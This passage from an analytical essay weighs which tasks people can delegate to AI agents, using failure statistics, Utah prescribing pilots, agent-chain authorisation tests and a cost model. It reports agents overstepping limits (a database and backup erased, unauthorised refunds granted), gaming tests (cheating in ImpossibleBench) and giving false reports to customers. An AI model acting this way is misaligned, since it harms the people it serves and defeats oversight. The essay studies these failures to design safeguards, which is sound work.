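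To hold an agent to such a target, someone has to know how many trials would show that it meets it. If the agent fails each trial independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, this chance must be at most 5%. Solving for n gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Showing that a failure rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 if one fails. The treasurer's monthly merge would take 250 years to supply 3,000 trials. A company that processes 2,000 receipts a day would have enough in a day and a half, if it could check every one.

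The treasurer can speed this up by running the agent on old ledgers and checking the results with a program, but the trials have to resemble the future work. Running 60 old ledgers 50 times each gives 3,000 trials, yet it reveals little about a ledger with a feature that none of the 60 had. The program also has to catch the failures. If it misses half, 3,000 apparent successes support a limit of only one in 500. The count has to restart with each new version of the model. The rule also gives no protection against an attacker, because the attacker chooses the input.

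By the same rule, confirming that an aircraft meets the aviation target would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure. A fleet of 1,000 airliners flying day and night would need more than 340 years to log those hours. Engineers therefore calculate the risk from the failure rates of parts and how many must fail together. If two independent units each fail once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. If 1% of their failures affect both units at once, they fail together about once in ten million hours, which is 100 times the target rate.

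Language models share far more of their errors than that. If the correlation of 0.25 that Gorbett and colleagues measured held for rare failures, adding a second model would reduce the failure rate only to about a quarter of what it was with one. Aviation regulators judge software by how strictly the developer specified, wrote and tested it, rather than by failure statistics, because design errors don't arise from wear. A program that checks the ledger could go through that process, but nobody can identify the part of a language model that keeps amounts unchanged.

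### Staged trust in Utah

Utah is testing whether AI systems can be trusted to prescribe with progressively less physician review. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes one of the state's newest pilots, in which an app from Nolla Health prescribes topical acne treatments to adults. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out. In the second stage, which runs to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily afterwards. In the third stage, physicians review a sample every week. The pilot ends in October 2027.

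It is unclear whether Nolla's system uses a language model. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, the company says the system chooses among preapproved treatments based on facial images and structured clinical data, and cannot write open-ended prescriptions. Simplify's *Nolla Health*, a profile on a jobs site, mentions vision transformers, which analyse images, and "multimodal models", which may include a language model. The pilot is therefore more useful as an example of how to extend trust than as evidence about how language models fail.

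The 3/p rule shows the most the stages could establish if every patient had a good result. The third row applies to two other Utah pilots, which review 1,250 cases before they switch to reviewing samples.

| Patients or cases without a failure | Failure rate ruled out with 95% confidence | Chance that an error affecting one in 1,000 has not yet appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Above 3% | 90% |
| 500 | Above 0.6% | 61% |
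| 1,250 | Above 0.24% | 29% |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% | 5% |

Reviewing the first 100 patients can reveal common mistakes but probably not a rare, serious one. Weekly sampling finds rare errors even more slowly. If physicians reviewed a tenth of prescriptions, an error that affected one patient in 1,000 would turn up in the sample about once in every 10,000 patients.

Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. At a 4% disagreement rate, the physicians in the first stage would object to about four of the 100 prescriptions. Some of those objections might concern a choice between two acceptable creams, so the agreement rate alone is a poor measure of safety.

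In another Utah pilot, a chatbot from Legion Health renews some psychiatric prescriptions. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that clinicians review the first 250 decisions in advance and must agree with more than 98% of them. They review the next 1,000 afterwards, and agreement must reach 99%. If clinicians would disagree with 3% of the system's decisions in the long run, it would still have about a 13% chance of passing the first stage by luck, but almost no chance of passing the second. The second stage is a much better test, but clinicians would detect a bad system at that stage only after patients had received their medicines.

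Agreement with clinicians is also a limited standard. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes an earlier pilot in which a system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides report that clinicians agreed with the system as often as with each other, that disagreements generally involved mild risks, and that one drug was removed from the pilot's list. These results are encouraging, but if two physicians agree on only 97% of cases, agreement with a physician can't show whether a system makes a serious error once in 1,000 cases. Reviewers who see the system's answer first may also accept it too readily, so the test would be stronger if they made their own decisions before seeing it.

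Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board wrote a letter of concern about Doctronic, and the Utah Department of Commerce replied in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026). TechRepublic cites an analysis in *JAMA Health Forum* that found meaningful safeguards in the Doctronic pilot, but limited evidence from before the launch and open questions about accountability.

Limits on what the systems may prescribe probably protect patients from rare errors better than the stages do. Nolla's system can't prescribe oral drugs or treat severe acne. Legion's can't start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Ordinary software can enforce these limits. Legion's system must also refer a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidality, mania or pregnancy, but this safeguard works only if the system recognises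 the signs.

Teams that extend trust in stages also need a way to reduce it. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI agents, warns that organisations under pressure to be productive keep increasing what they delegate. It recommends a register of every delegated task, with its error record and the reason for its current level of autonomy. It says that moving a task back to closer supervision should be routine and carry no stigma. It also recommends that teams set aside time for checking and record how often reviewers accept faulty work. For the treasurer, a short list of delegated tasks would be enough, with a rule that work from any new model version is fully checked again.

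### Permissions along a chain of agents

Permissions are harder to enforce when one agent passes work to another. In *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) used synthetic data to test a prototype for healthcare reimbursement. A patient's agent authorises a claim of up to €120, the hospital's agent validates it, and the insurer's agent decides whether to approve it. The insurer's agent has to verify separately that the hospital's agent sent the request and that the patient's agent authorised the amount, because proof of one doesn't establish the other.

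In the prototype, each agent signs its own messages with a private key. The authorisation carries a code computed from its contents and a secret key that the agents share, so if someone without the key changes the amount, the code no longer matches. Expiry times and single-use numbers stop an attacker from reusing an old request. If any required check fails, the receiving agent does not carry out the request.

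Donno and colleagues tried 15 kinds of attack, including impersonating a sender, changing the beneficiary and replaying an old authorisation. The prototype rejected 14 but accepted one, in which they added the power to approve reimbursements to the permissions that the patient's agent had passed to the hospital's agent. The checking program confirmed that the right agents appeared in the right order, but it didn't compare each agent's permissions with those of the agent before it. Tomašev and colleagues call the missing rule privilege attenuation: an agent can pass on only those of its own permissions that the next task needs. Donno and colleagues tested this check in isolation, and an outsider would have needed the shared key to exploit the gap in the whole system.

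A separate experiment exposed a more serious weakness. The hospital's agent, which held the shared key legitimately, raised the limit from €120 to €9,000 and computed a new seal, and the altered request passed every check. The seal proves only that someone with the key produced it, and every agent in the chain that creates or verifies authorisations has the key. One remedy is to have the patient's agent sign the original authorisation with a key that no other agent holds, and to allow later agents only to narrow that authorisation. This makes keys and policies harder to manage.

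Donno and colleagues also repeated five of the attacks 100 times each, and the prototype rejected all 500 attempts. A program makes the same decision each time it gets the same kind of input, so the repetitions provide almost no evidence about untried attacks. The 3/p rule therefore can't be used here to put the failure rate below 0.6%. Donno and colleagues acknowledge that the repetitions don't estimate how often the design would detect arbitrary attacks.

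The full set of checks took a median of about five milliseconds, excluding network delays, so speed is no reason to leave them out. But they control only who may do what, so a properly signed claim for €110 would pass even if the hospital's agent had invented the treatment. If the treasurer uses one agent to sort receipts and another to merge the ledger, the same kind of check can stop the first from giving the second access to the bank, but it can't detect a receipt in the wrong category.

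### Public rules

The law can hold someone responsible for an agent's errors without making them less frequent. Utah has agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against Legion, but the Utah Department of Commerce says the agreement doesn't waive liability if a patient is harmed. States also can't waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla pilot raises the question of whether the system is a medical device that needs federal review before going on the market.

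The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk uses, such as selecting job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it, and the Act specifically mentions automation bias. These requirements were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to no later than December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The listed uses do not include ordinary bookkeeping for a charity. Where the rules apply, the power to override or stop a system protects people from silent errors only if the overseer has some way to find them.

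Singapore's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from January 2026, recommends that organisations limit an agent's tools, data and autonomy before deploying it, and decide in advance where a person must approve its actions. This approach is close to the engineering view and to David C's advice for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, because limits on access work even if the model fails.

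## Which tasks can be delegated, and on which view

A task is worth delegating if the agent and its mistakes cost less than a person and that person's mistakes.

### A decision rule

The average cost of delegating a job is

r + c + p × d × w + p × (1 − d) × L

Here r is the cost of running the agent and c the cost of checking its work. The agent makes a serious mistake with probability p, and the check catches a share d of those mistakes. Redoing a rejected job costs w, and an uncaught mistake costs L.

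The figures below for the ledger merge are illustrative. Running the agent costs $2. Its chance of a serious mistake is 6.5%, the rate at which Gemini 3.1 Pro failed critically on its first round trip in DELEGATE-52. A badly damaged ledger that reaches the annual accounts costs the charity $5,000. A bookkeeper charges $80 for four hours' work and lets a serious mistake through once in 200 merges.

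| Who does the merge | Work and checking | Redoing rejected merges | Uncaught mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper | $80.00 | – | $25.00 | $105.00 |
| Agent, unchecked | $2.00 | – | $325.00 | $327.00 |
| Agent, and the treasurer reads every line | $62.00 | $4.68 | $32.50 | $99.18 |
| Agent, and a program reconciles the two files | $7.00 | $4.94 | $16.25 | $28.19 |

The third row assumes that the treasurer spends three hours reading, at the bookkeeper's wage, and finds 90% of the mistakes. The saving is then too small to be worth the trouble. In the last row the program costs $5 per merge and catches 95%. (The bookkeeper may also slip when redoing a rejected merge, which would add about $1.50.)

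Most of these guesses could be quite wrong without changing the ranking. The agent is cheaper than the bookkeeper as long as the program catches more than about 71% of the agent's mistakes. Without a check, the agent is cheaper only if it fails in fewer than about 2% of merges or an uncaught mistake costs less than $1,300.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, analyse a more general version of this choice, in which a worker decides how often to delegate and how much effort to put into checking. They prove that the best choice changes abruptly, because the expected gain or loss is proportional to how often the worker delegates. It is therefore best to delegate either every time or never, and a tiny difference in checking skill can change which is better. In the ledger example, the bookkeeper is slightly cheaper when the program catches 70% of mistakes,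 but the agent is cheaper at 72%.

Their second result concerns who bears the loss. Suppose an employee does the merge, would bear only $500 of the $5,000 loss, in the form of blame and extra work, and can check only by reading every line. For the employee, the merge costs about $82 by hand, $70 with the agent and a careful reading, and $34 with the agent alone. Using the agent alone is therefore cheapest for the employee, even though it is the most expensive option for the charity. This can happen without anyone being lazy or biased, although the theorem can't show how common it is in real offices.

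A better model can also lead to more mistakes in the accounts. If the agent's failure rate dropped from 6.5% to 1%, reading every line would cost $60 and prevent about $44 in losses, so a sensible treasurer would stop reading. The total cost would fall to $52, but mistakes would reach the accounts in 1% of merges, up from 0.65% when the agent was worse and the treasurer checked its work.

### Where the rule breaks down

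The rule treats p as a fixed property of the job, but someone trying to cause the mistake can raise it. A determined supplier can push p close to 1 for a single receipt, and can bring d close to 0 by aiming for a mistake that the reconciliation program doesn't look for. The treasurer then pays L, however good the average rates were. The treasurer still controls only L, and can reduce it by limiting what the agent can reach.

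An average cost is also useless as a guide if a single loss would be ruinous. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) reports that a trading agent sent $250,000 instead of a small tip, and that users are responsible for such errors. If an agent had one chance in 100,000 of making such a payment on each job, the average cost would be $2.50 a job, but the first such payment would close a charity with $200,000 in reserves. The charity's treasurer would also need about 300,000 trials without such an error to confirm that the chance was so low.

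People usually insure against rare, ruinous losses. This works because an insurer's customers seldom all have a fire in the same week. PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI’s Hidden Ceiling?* (2026) describes the difficulty with AI as accumulation risk, meaning that one shared model or event could cause losses at many companies at once. If the same fault hits every customer, the insurer has no unaffected customers whose premiums can cover the losses.

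Small, frequent errors cause a different problem, because nobody may ever measure them. Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe*, a summary of a CNBC report by Barbara Booth, mentions a customer service agent that granted unauthorised refunds to win good reviews, and warns that minor errors can grow for weeks or months before anyone notices. If a company's agent overpaid by $3 on 1% of 2,000 receipts a day, the company would lose about $22,000 a year. But no single payment would look worth investigating, and a manager applying the rule would put p at zero. Checking 50 random receipts thoroughly each day would turn up an overpayment about every other day.

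### Nine tasks and four properties

Four properties of a task largely determine the terms of the rule. If the task is easy to check, c is low and d is high. If its effects are easy to undo, L is small. If it exposes the system to text from strangers, p becomes an unreliable measure. Longer tasks also tend to have a higher p.

| Task | Easy to check? | Easy to undo? | Strangers' text? | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
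| Code with good tests | Yes, by running the tests | Yes, before release | Sometimes | Minutes to days |
| Machine-checked proof | Yes, except for the statement itself | Yes | Rarely | Any |
| First drafts | Only by reading | Yes, until someone sends it | Sometimes | Short |
| Legal research | Partly | Until a lawyer relies on it | Often | Hours |
| Long edits to records | With a program that compares versions | If someone kept the original | Sometimes | Long |
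| Customer refunds | The amount is, the conversation isn't | Seldom | Always | Short |
| Mail with sending rights | Hardly | No | Always | Never finished |
| Routine prescriptions | Only by a clinician | Partly | Patients' answers | Short |
| Changes to a live database | On a copy | Only from a separate backup | Rarely | Short |

Task length matters in everyday use as well as on benchmarks. In a January 2026 analysis of real conversations, Anthropic found that Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that the company's estimate of AI's effect on productivity fell by roughly half once it allowed for failed tasks. The data are from November 2025 and several generations of models have come out since, so the success rates are out of date, though the pattern may still hold.

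### Code, proofs and first drafts

Programmers have delegated far more than people in any other field. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million tool calls by its customers' agents and found that software engineering accounted for nearly half, while no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Anthropic attributes this to software engineers being the first to build such tools and use them at scale. Their work also suits delegation, because a test can reject a bad change in seconds and version control can restore the previous code.

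In a study of about 400,000 coding sessions, Anthropic reports that coding agents now work on more than twice as large a proportion of GitHub projects as they did in late 2025. This growth doesn't show that the code is correct, and how people supervise the agents is more informative. New users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in, though these figures can't show how many errors they missed.

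Whether coding can be delegated safely depends on the quality of the tests. The agent must not be able to edit them, and preferably not read them, since hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating in ImpossibleBench. The agent also needs to work away from live systems. If the tests cover little of what the code should do, coding belongs with the tasks that are hard to check.

The only safeguard a machine-checked proof needs is for a person to read the statement it proves. Hilbert scored nearly perfectly on competition problems, but people had already written the formal statements for those problems. Writing them can be the hardest part of proving new software correct, so Hilbert's score is little evidence that it could produce proven accounting software.

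First drafts are safe to delegate because an error does almost no harm until someone sends the draft out, and the writer was going to read and rewrite it anyway. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial with law students by Schwarcz and colleagues, which AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) summarises. AI tools raised the students' productivity by 38% to 140% on five of six legal tasks. With a tool that based its answers on retrieved sources, the finished work contained about as many fabrications as work done without AI. With o1-preview, an early reasoning model, the analysis was deeper but contained new fabrications.

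The students who used o1-preview had read their own work and still handed in false claims. The author of a draft should therefore trace every factual claim to a source before it goes out. People skip this step under time pressure, and the draft is then treated as finished without anyone having decided that it is.

### Long edits and live databases

Long edits to records are the clearest case where the decision to delegate depends on the setup. In DELEGATE-52, the best model lost about a fifth of a document's content over 20 interactions. The merge is easily worth delegating if the treasurer keeps the original and has a program that compares every line, but not without such a program. Minutes, contracts and policies have no totals to reconcile, and a comparison that highlights changed words will highlight the intended changes along with the errors. For these documents, the best safeguard is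 to let the agent propose individual replacements that a person accepts or rejects, and to lock the rest of the text.

Whether an agent can safely change a live database depends on whether anyone can undo the change. At PocketOS, the agent erased a backup along with the database. It is safer for the agent to write the change as a script and run it on a copy. A person or a program then compares the copy before and after, and a separate account with its own permissions applies the script to the live database. The backup has to be stored where the agent's credentials don't give access to it.

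Some companies already let agents work close to live systems. Anthropic's sample includes a group of actions that deploy fixes to live web applications. These actions averaged 3.6 for risk and 4.8 for autonomy on a ten-point scale. The autonomy score means the typical agent was partly following explicit instructions. Claude estimated these scores, and Anthropic could not always tell a real deployment from a test.

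### Customer refunds

Companies are now selling ready-made agents that handle refunds. The customer service product from Amazon's cloud business has added agents that predict returns and process refunds, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026).

An ordinary program, rather than the model, can control much of a refund agent's work. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of how well language models grade agents' work, lists eight rules for an agent that handles refunds for an online shop. These include verifying the customer's identity, confirming that the order is eligible before any money moves, refunding exactly the authorised amount, and passing ineligible requests to a person. A program can enforce all of these by looking up the order and refusing any payment the rules don't allow. The customer's messages to the agent can't change the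 facts the program checks, such as the delivery date.

The last of the eight rules is that the agent's reply must assert only what the agent has observed, and no program can enforce that. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) has several test tasks in which an agent could break this rule. In one, the user asks the agent to issue a goodwill credit and confirm it to the customer, but none of the agent's tools can issue credits. In another, the customer claims in a comment on the support ticket that a staff member already agreed to a full refund. In a third, the company instructs the agent never to say that a refund was denied, and to say instead that the request is with the finance department. Nobody has sent the request there, so an agent that obeys gives the customer a false report.

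When a chatbot falsely promises a refund, the business can lose more than the refund. *Courts to Companies* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay when chatbots invent policies.

The figures from actual use are impressive, but they measure automation and savings rather than correctness. Airbnb's AI resolved about 40% of customer support issues without a person in the latest quarter, up from 33% the quarter before, and support cost per booking fell 17% in a year, according to analysts quoted in Morningstar's *Airbnb AI Products Gain Traction, Cut Costs* (2026). Complaints will reveal only some of the errors, because a customer who gets too little will probably complain but one who gets too much has no reason to. From 1 January, a new California rule requires businesses to try to connect chatbot customers to a person within 15 minutes or call them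 back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). This helps people whom the chatbot has wrongly refused, but it won't expose overpayments, since an overpaid customer has no reason to use it.

The case of Klarna, a payments company, shows how hard it is to judge such a system from outside. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that the company's chief executive said in 2025 that relying on AI had led to "lower quality" and that the company was recruiting people again. Yet Customer Experience Dive reports that Klarna's assistant handled two-thirds of inquiries, and that the company claims customers are as satisfied with it as with human agents. Both may be true if the assistant handles the simple questions and people handle the rest, as an analyst quoted by Customer Experience Dive expects.

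L'Oréal's arrangement carries less risk. Advisers used to spend ten minutes clicking through about 15 screens to issue a discount code, and now they type a request to an AI. Handling time per case fell 64%, according to PYMNTS's *L'Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026). The adviser still decides who gets a discount, so a customer would have to persuade the adviser, not the AI. A company can get much of the saving this way without knowing whether models can resist manipulation.

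### Legal research

A program can catch invented court decisions like those in *Mata v. Avianca*, but someone still has to read the real ones, which limits how much research a lawyer can delegate.

Current tools are good at finding answers. The evaluation company Vals AI gave 200 legal research questions to four AI tools and a group of practising lawyers. *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* (Scott, 2025) reports that the tools did better overall, but the lawyers did better on questions that needed deeper nuance. The tools also struggled with questions that spanned several jurisdictions or concerned specific citations, according to *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds*. Citations were already a weakness at the time of GPT-4, when *Hallucination-Free?* found that research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated more than 17%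 of the time, although one provider had promised "hallucination-free" citations.

The solicitors' regulator in England and Wales, the SRA, responded by keeping case law out of the work it let AI do. In 2025 it authorised Garfield.Law, the first law firm there to provide its services purely through AI. Garfield helps small businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court. The system can't propose case law and must get the client's approval for every step. Named solicitors answer for its mistakes, and the firm must carry insurance. Claims are limited to £10,000, which caps most of the damage a lost case could do.

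Thomas (2026), in *Future of law*, describes a system in which a rule-based program has overall control and uses a language model for parts of the job, and a lawyer checks any document the model has helped to write. LawFairy, an immigration firm that the SRA authorised in February 2026, applies fixed rules to questions such as visa eligibility and flags cases that need human judgement. Sönke Lund, a lawyer who follows the subject for the International Bar Association, warns that such a system may not detect when the facts of a case fall under an exception that its rules leave out, and so would never flag the case.

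There is still little evidence of results, and one case can't establish an error rate. Garfield claimed its first litigation win in June 2026, a £7,000 judgment for a freelancer whose client hadn't paid, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *First litigation win for AI law firm* (2026). Garfield's chief executive, Philip Young, told Thomas that lawyers now rarely change anything the system produces, and that their review may soon add more risk than it removes. He could be right about standard debt letters. But reviewers also change little when they have stopped reading closely, so a low correction rate doesn't show that the documents are accurate. Garfield could test the review by planting errors in some of the documents and counting how many the lawyers catch.

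### Mail and prescriptions

An assistant that reads and answers the treasurer's mail has all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, and nobody can take back an email it has sent. Hed Kovetz, a security expert interviewed for CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, says he would love the help but won't connect any commercial agent to his email or bank account. He worries that others could take advantage of the agent and that it could exceed its instructions. The evidence on planted text supports the first concern, and the evidence on overstepping supports the second.

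Banks delegate part of their email work to agents. At BNY, an agent can read a client's email about an unsettled transfer and pull the relevant records overnight in New York, but its authority is limited, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026). Looking up records and preparing an answer is most of the work, but almost all of the risk comes from the steps after that.

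For an individual, Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox* recommends keeping Claude's default setting of asking before sending. As the agent does more, approval fatigue makes that advice harder to follow. In Anthropic's sample, only 0.8% of actions seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If only irreversible actions needed approval, an agent that takes 200 actions a day would need it for one or two of them, few enough to read properly. A mail agent would have a much higher share of irreversible actions because its job is to send messages. An organisation with a lot of mail could let the agent send a few fixed replies without approval, such as an acknowledgement with no free text.

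Routine prescriptions are less exposed to manipulation but require more trust in the system, because they can't be checked automatically and a rare error is discovered only after the patient has taken the medicine. Utah's pilots are the main evidence from actual use, but they are too small to rule out such errors, so most of the protection has to come from the short list of permitted drugs.

### Three groups of tasks

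The three views agree about more of these tasks than one might expect.

| Status | Task | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Passes on every view | Code with good tests | The agent can't alter the tests or reach live systems |
| Passes on every view | Machine-checked proof | A person has read the statement |
| Passes on every view | First drafts | The author verifies the facts before anyone relies on them |
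| Passes on no view as usually set up | Long edits to records | The model rewrites the file and nothing compares it with the original |
| Passes on no view as usually set up | Mail with sending rights | Strangers' text can trigger a message that nobody can recall |
| Passes on no view as usually set up | Changes to a live database | One command can destroy the data and the backup |
| Depends on the view | Customer refunds | Whether training can make models resist persuasive customers |
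| Depends on the view | Legal research | Whether training can make models report sources faithfully |
| Depends on the view | Routine prescriptions | Whether rare errors keep falling as models improve |

The first three tasks can be delegated because something other than the model decides whether to accept the work. Even if every failure is structural, that check still rejects a false proof. People who expect stronger models to exploit their graders would object to the entry on code if the agent could change the tests.

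Even people who trust the surrounding system can't recommend delegating the middle three tasks, because the usual setup has no such system. Supporters of better training can't either, since the improvements they promise are in later models, and current models still damage files and exceed their instructions. These judgements are about the setup, which the person delegating can change. The treasurer's merge moves to the first group once a program compares the two files, and mail does too if the agent only prepares drafts.

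In the last group, part of each task is already safe to delegate on the engineering view. A shop can delegate refunds that follow from the order record, up to a limit, and a clinic can limit the drugs on the list. The disagreement is about the rest. If failures follow from how language models work, a person will always have to decide on goodwill refunds and read the cited cases. If they come from training, that need should shrink with each generation of models, and companies could reasonably start relaxing their checks as measured error rates fall. At present, the first, more cautious view is the safer one for refunds, because customers can keep trying. The case for it is weaker in legal research, where usually nobody is attacking the system and models already fabricate on a much smaller share of questions than they used to.

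### The cost of delegating too little

Refusing to delegate also costs money. On the illustrative figures, a treasurer who keeps paying the bookkeeper when a reconciliation program is available spends about $77 more per merge, or more than $900 a year. The accounts are no safer, because the bookkeeper's uncaught mistakes cost an average of $25 per merge, compared with $16 for the checked agent's.

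Anthropic believes that people generally delegate less than they could, and calls the gap a "deployment overhang". Its evidence is that the longest uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases, so part of it probably came from users trusting models with work the models could already do. Anthropic also points to METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while noting that the two measures aren't directly comparable. The estimate is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is for a 50% success rate, and a user who doesn't delegate a task with even odds of failure isn't being too cautious. Anthropic also earns more when people delegate more. Ivanova cites an IBM survey in which only one in four AI projects delivered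 the promised return, which suggests that many organisations delegate too much.

Some teams may be supervising the wrong tasks. Anthropic found that people were involved in 87% of its customers' tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex. Complex tasks have too many steps for anyone to approve each one, and experienced users may take on more of these tasks. Even so, a team that approves one-line edits by hand could check them with a test instead and spend the time reading the results of longer tasks.

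Caution does the most harm to people who have no good alternative. When the SRA approved Garfield, its chief executive, Paul Philip, said that many people and small businesses struggle to get legal services at all. The decision rule compares the agent with a person, but a freelancer with an unpaid invoice of a few thousand pounds may not be able to afford a solicitor and would otherwise write off the debt. A system that makes more mistakes than a solicitor could still be worth using for them, provided that losing the case doesn't cost more than giving up.
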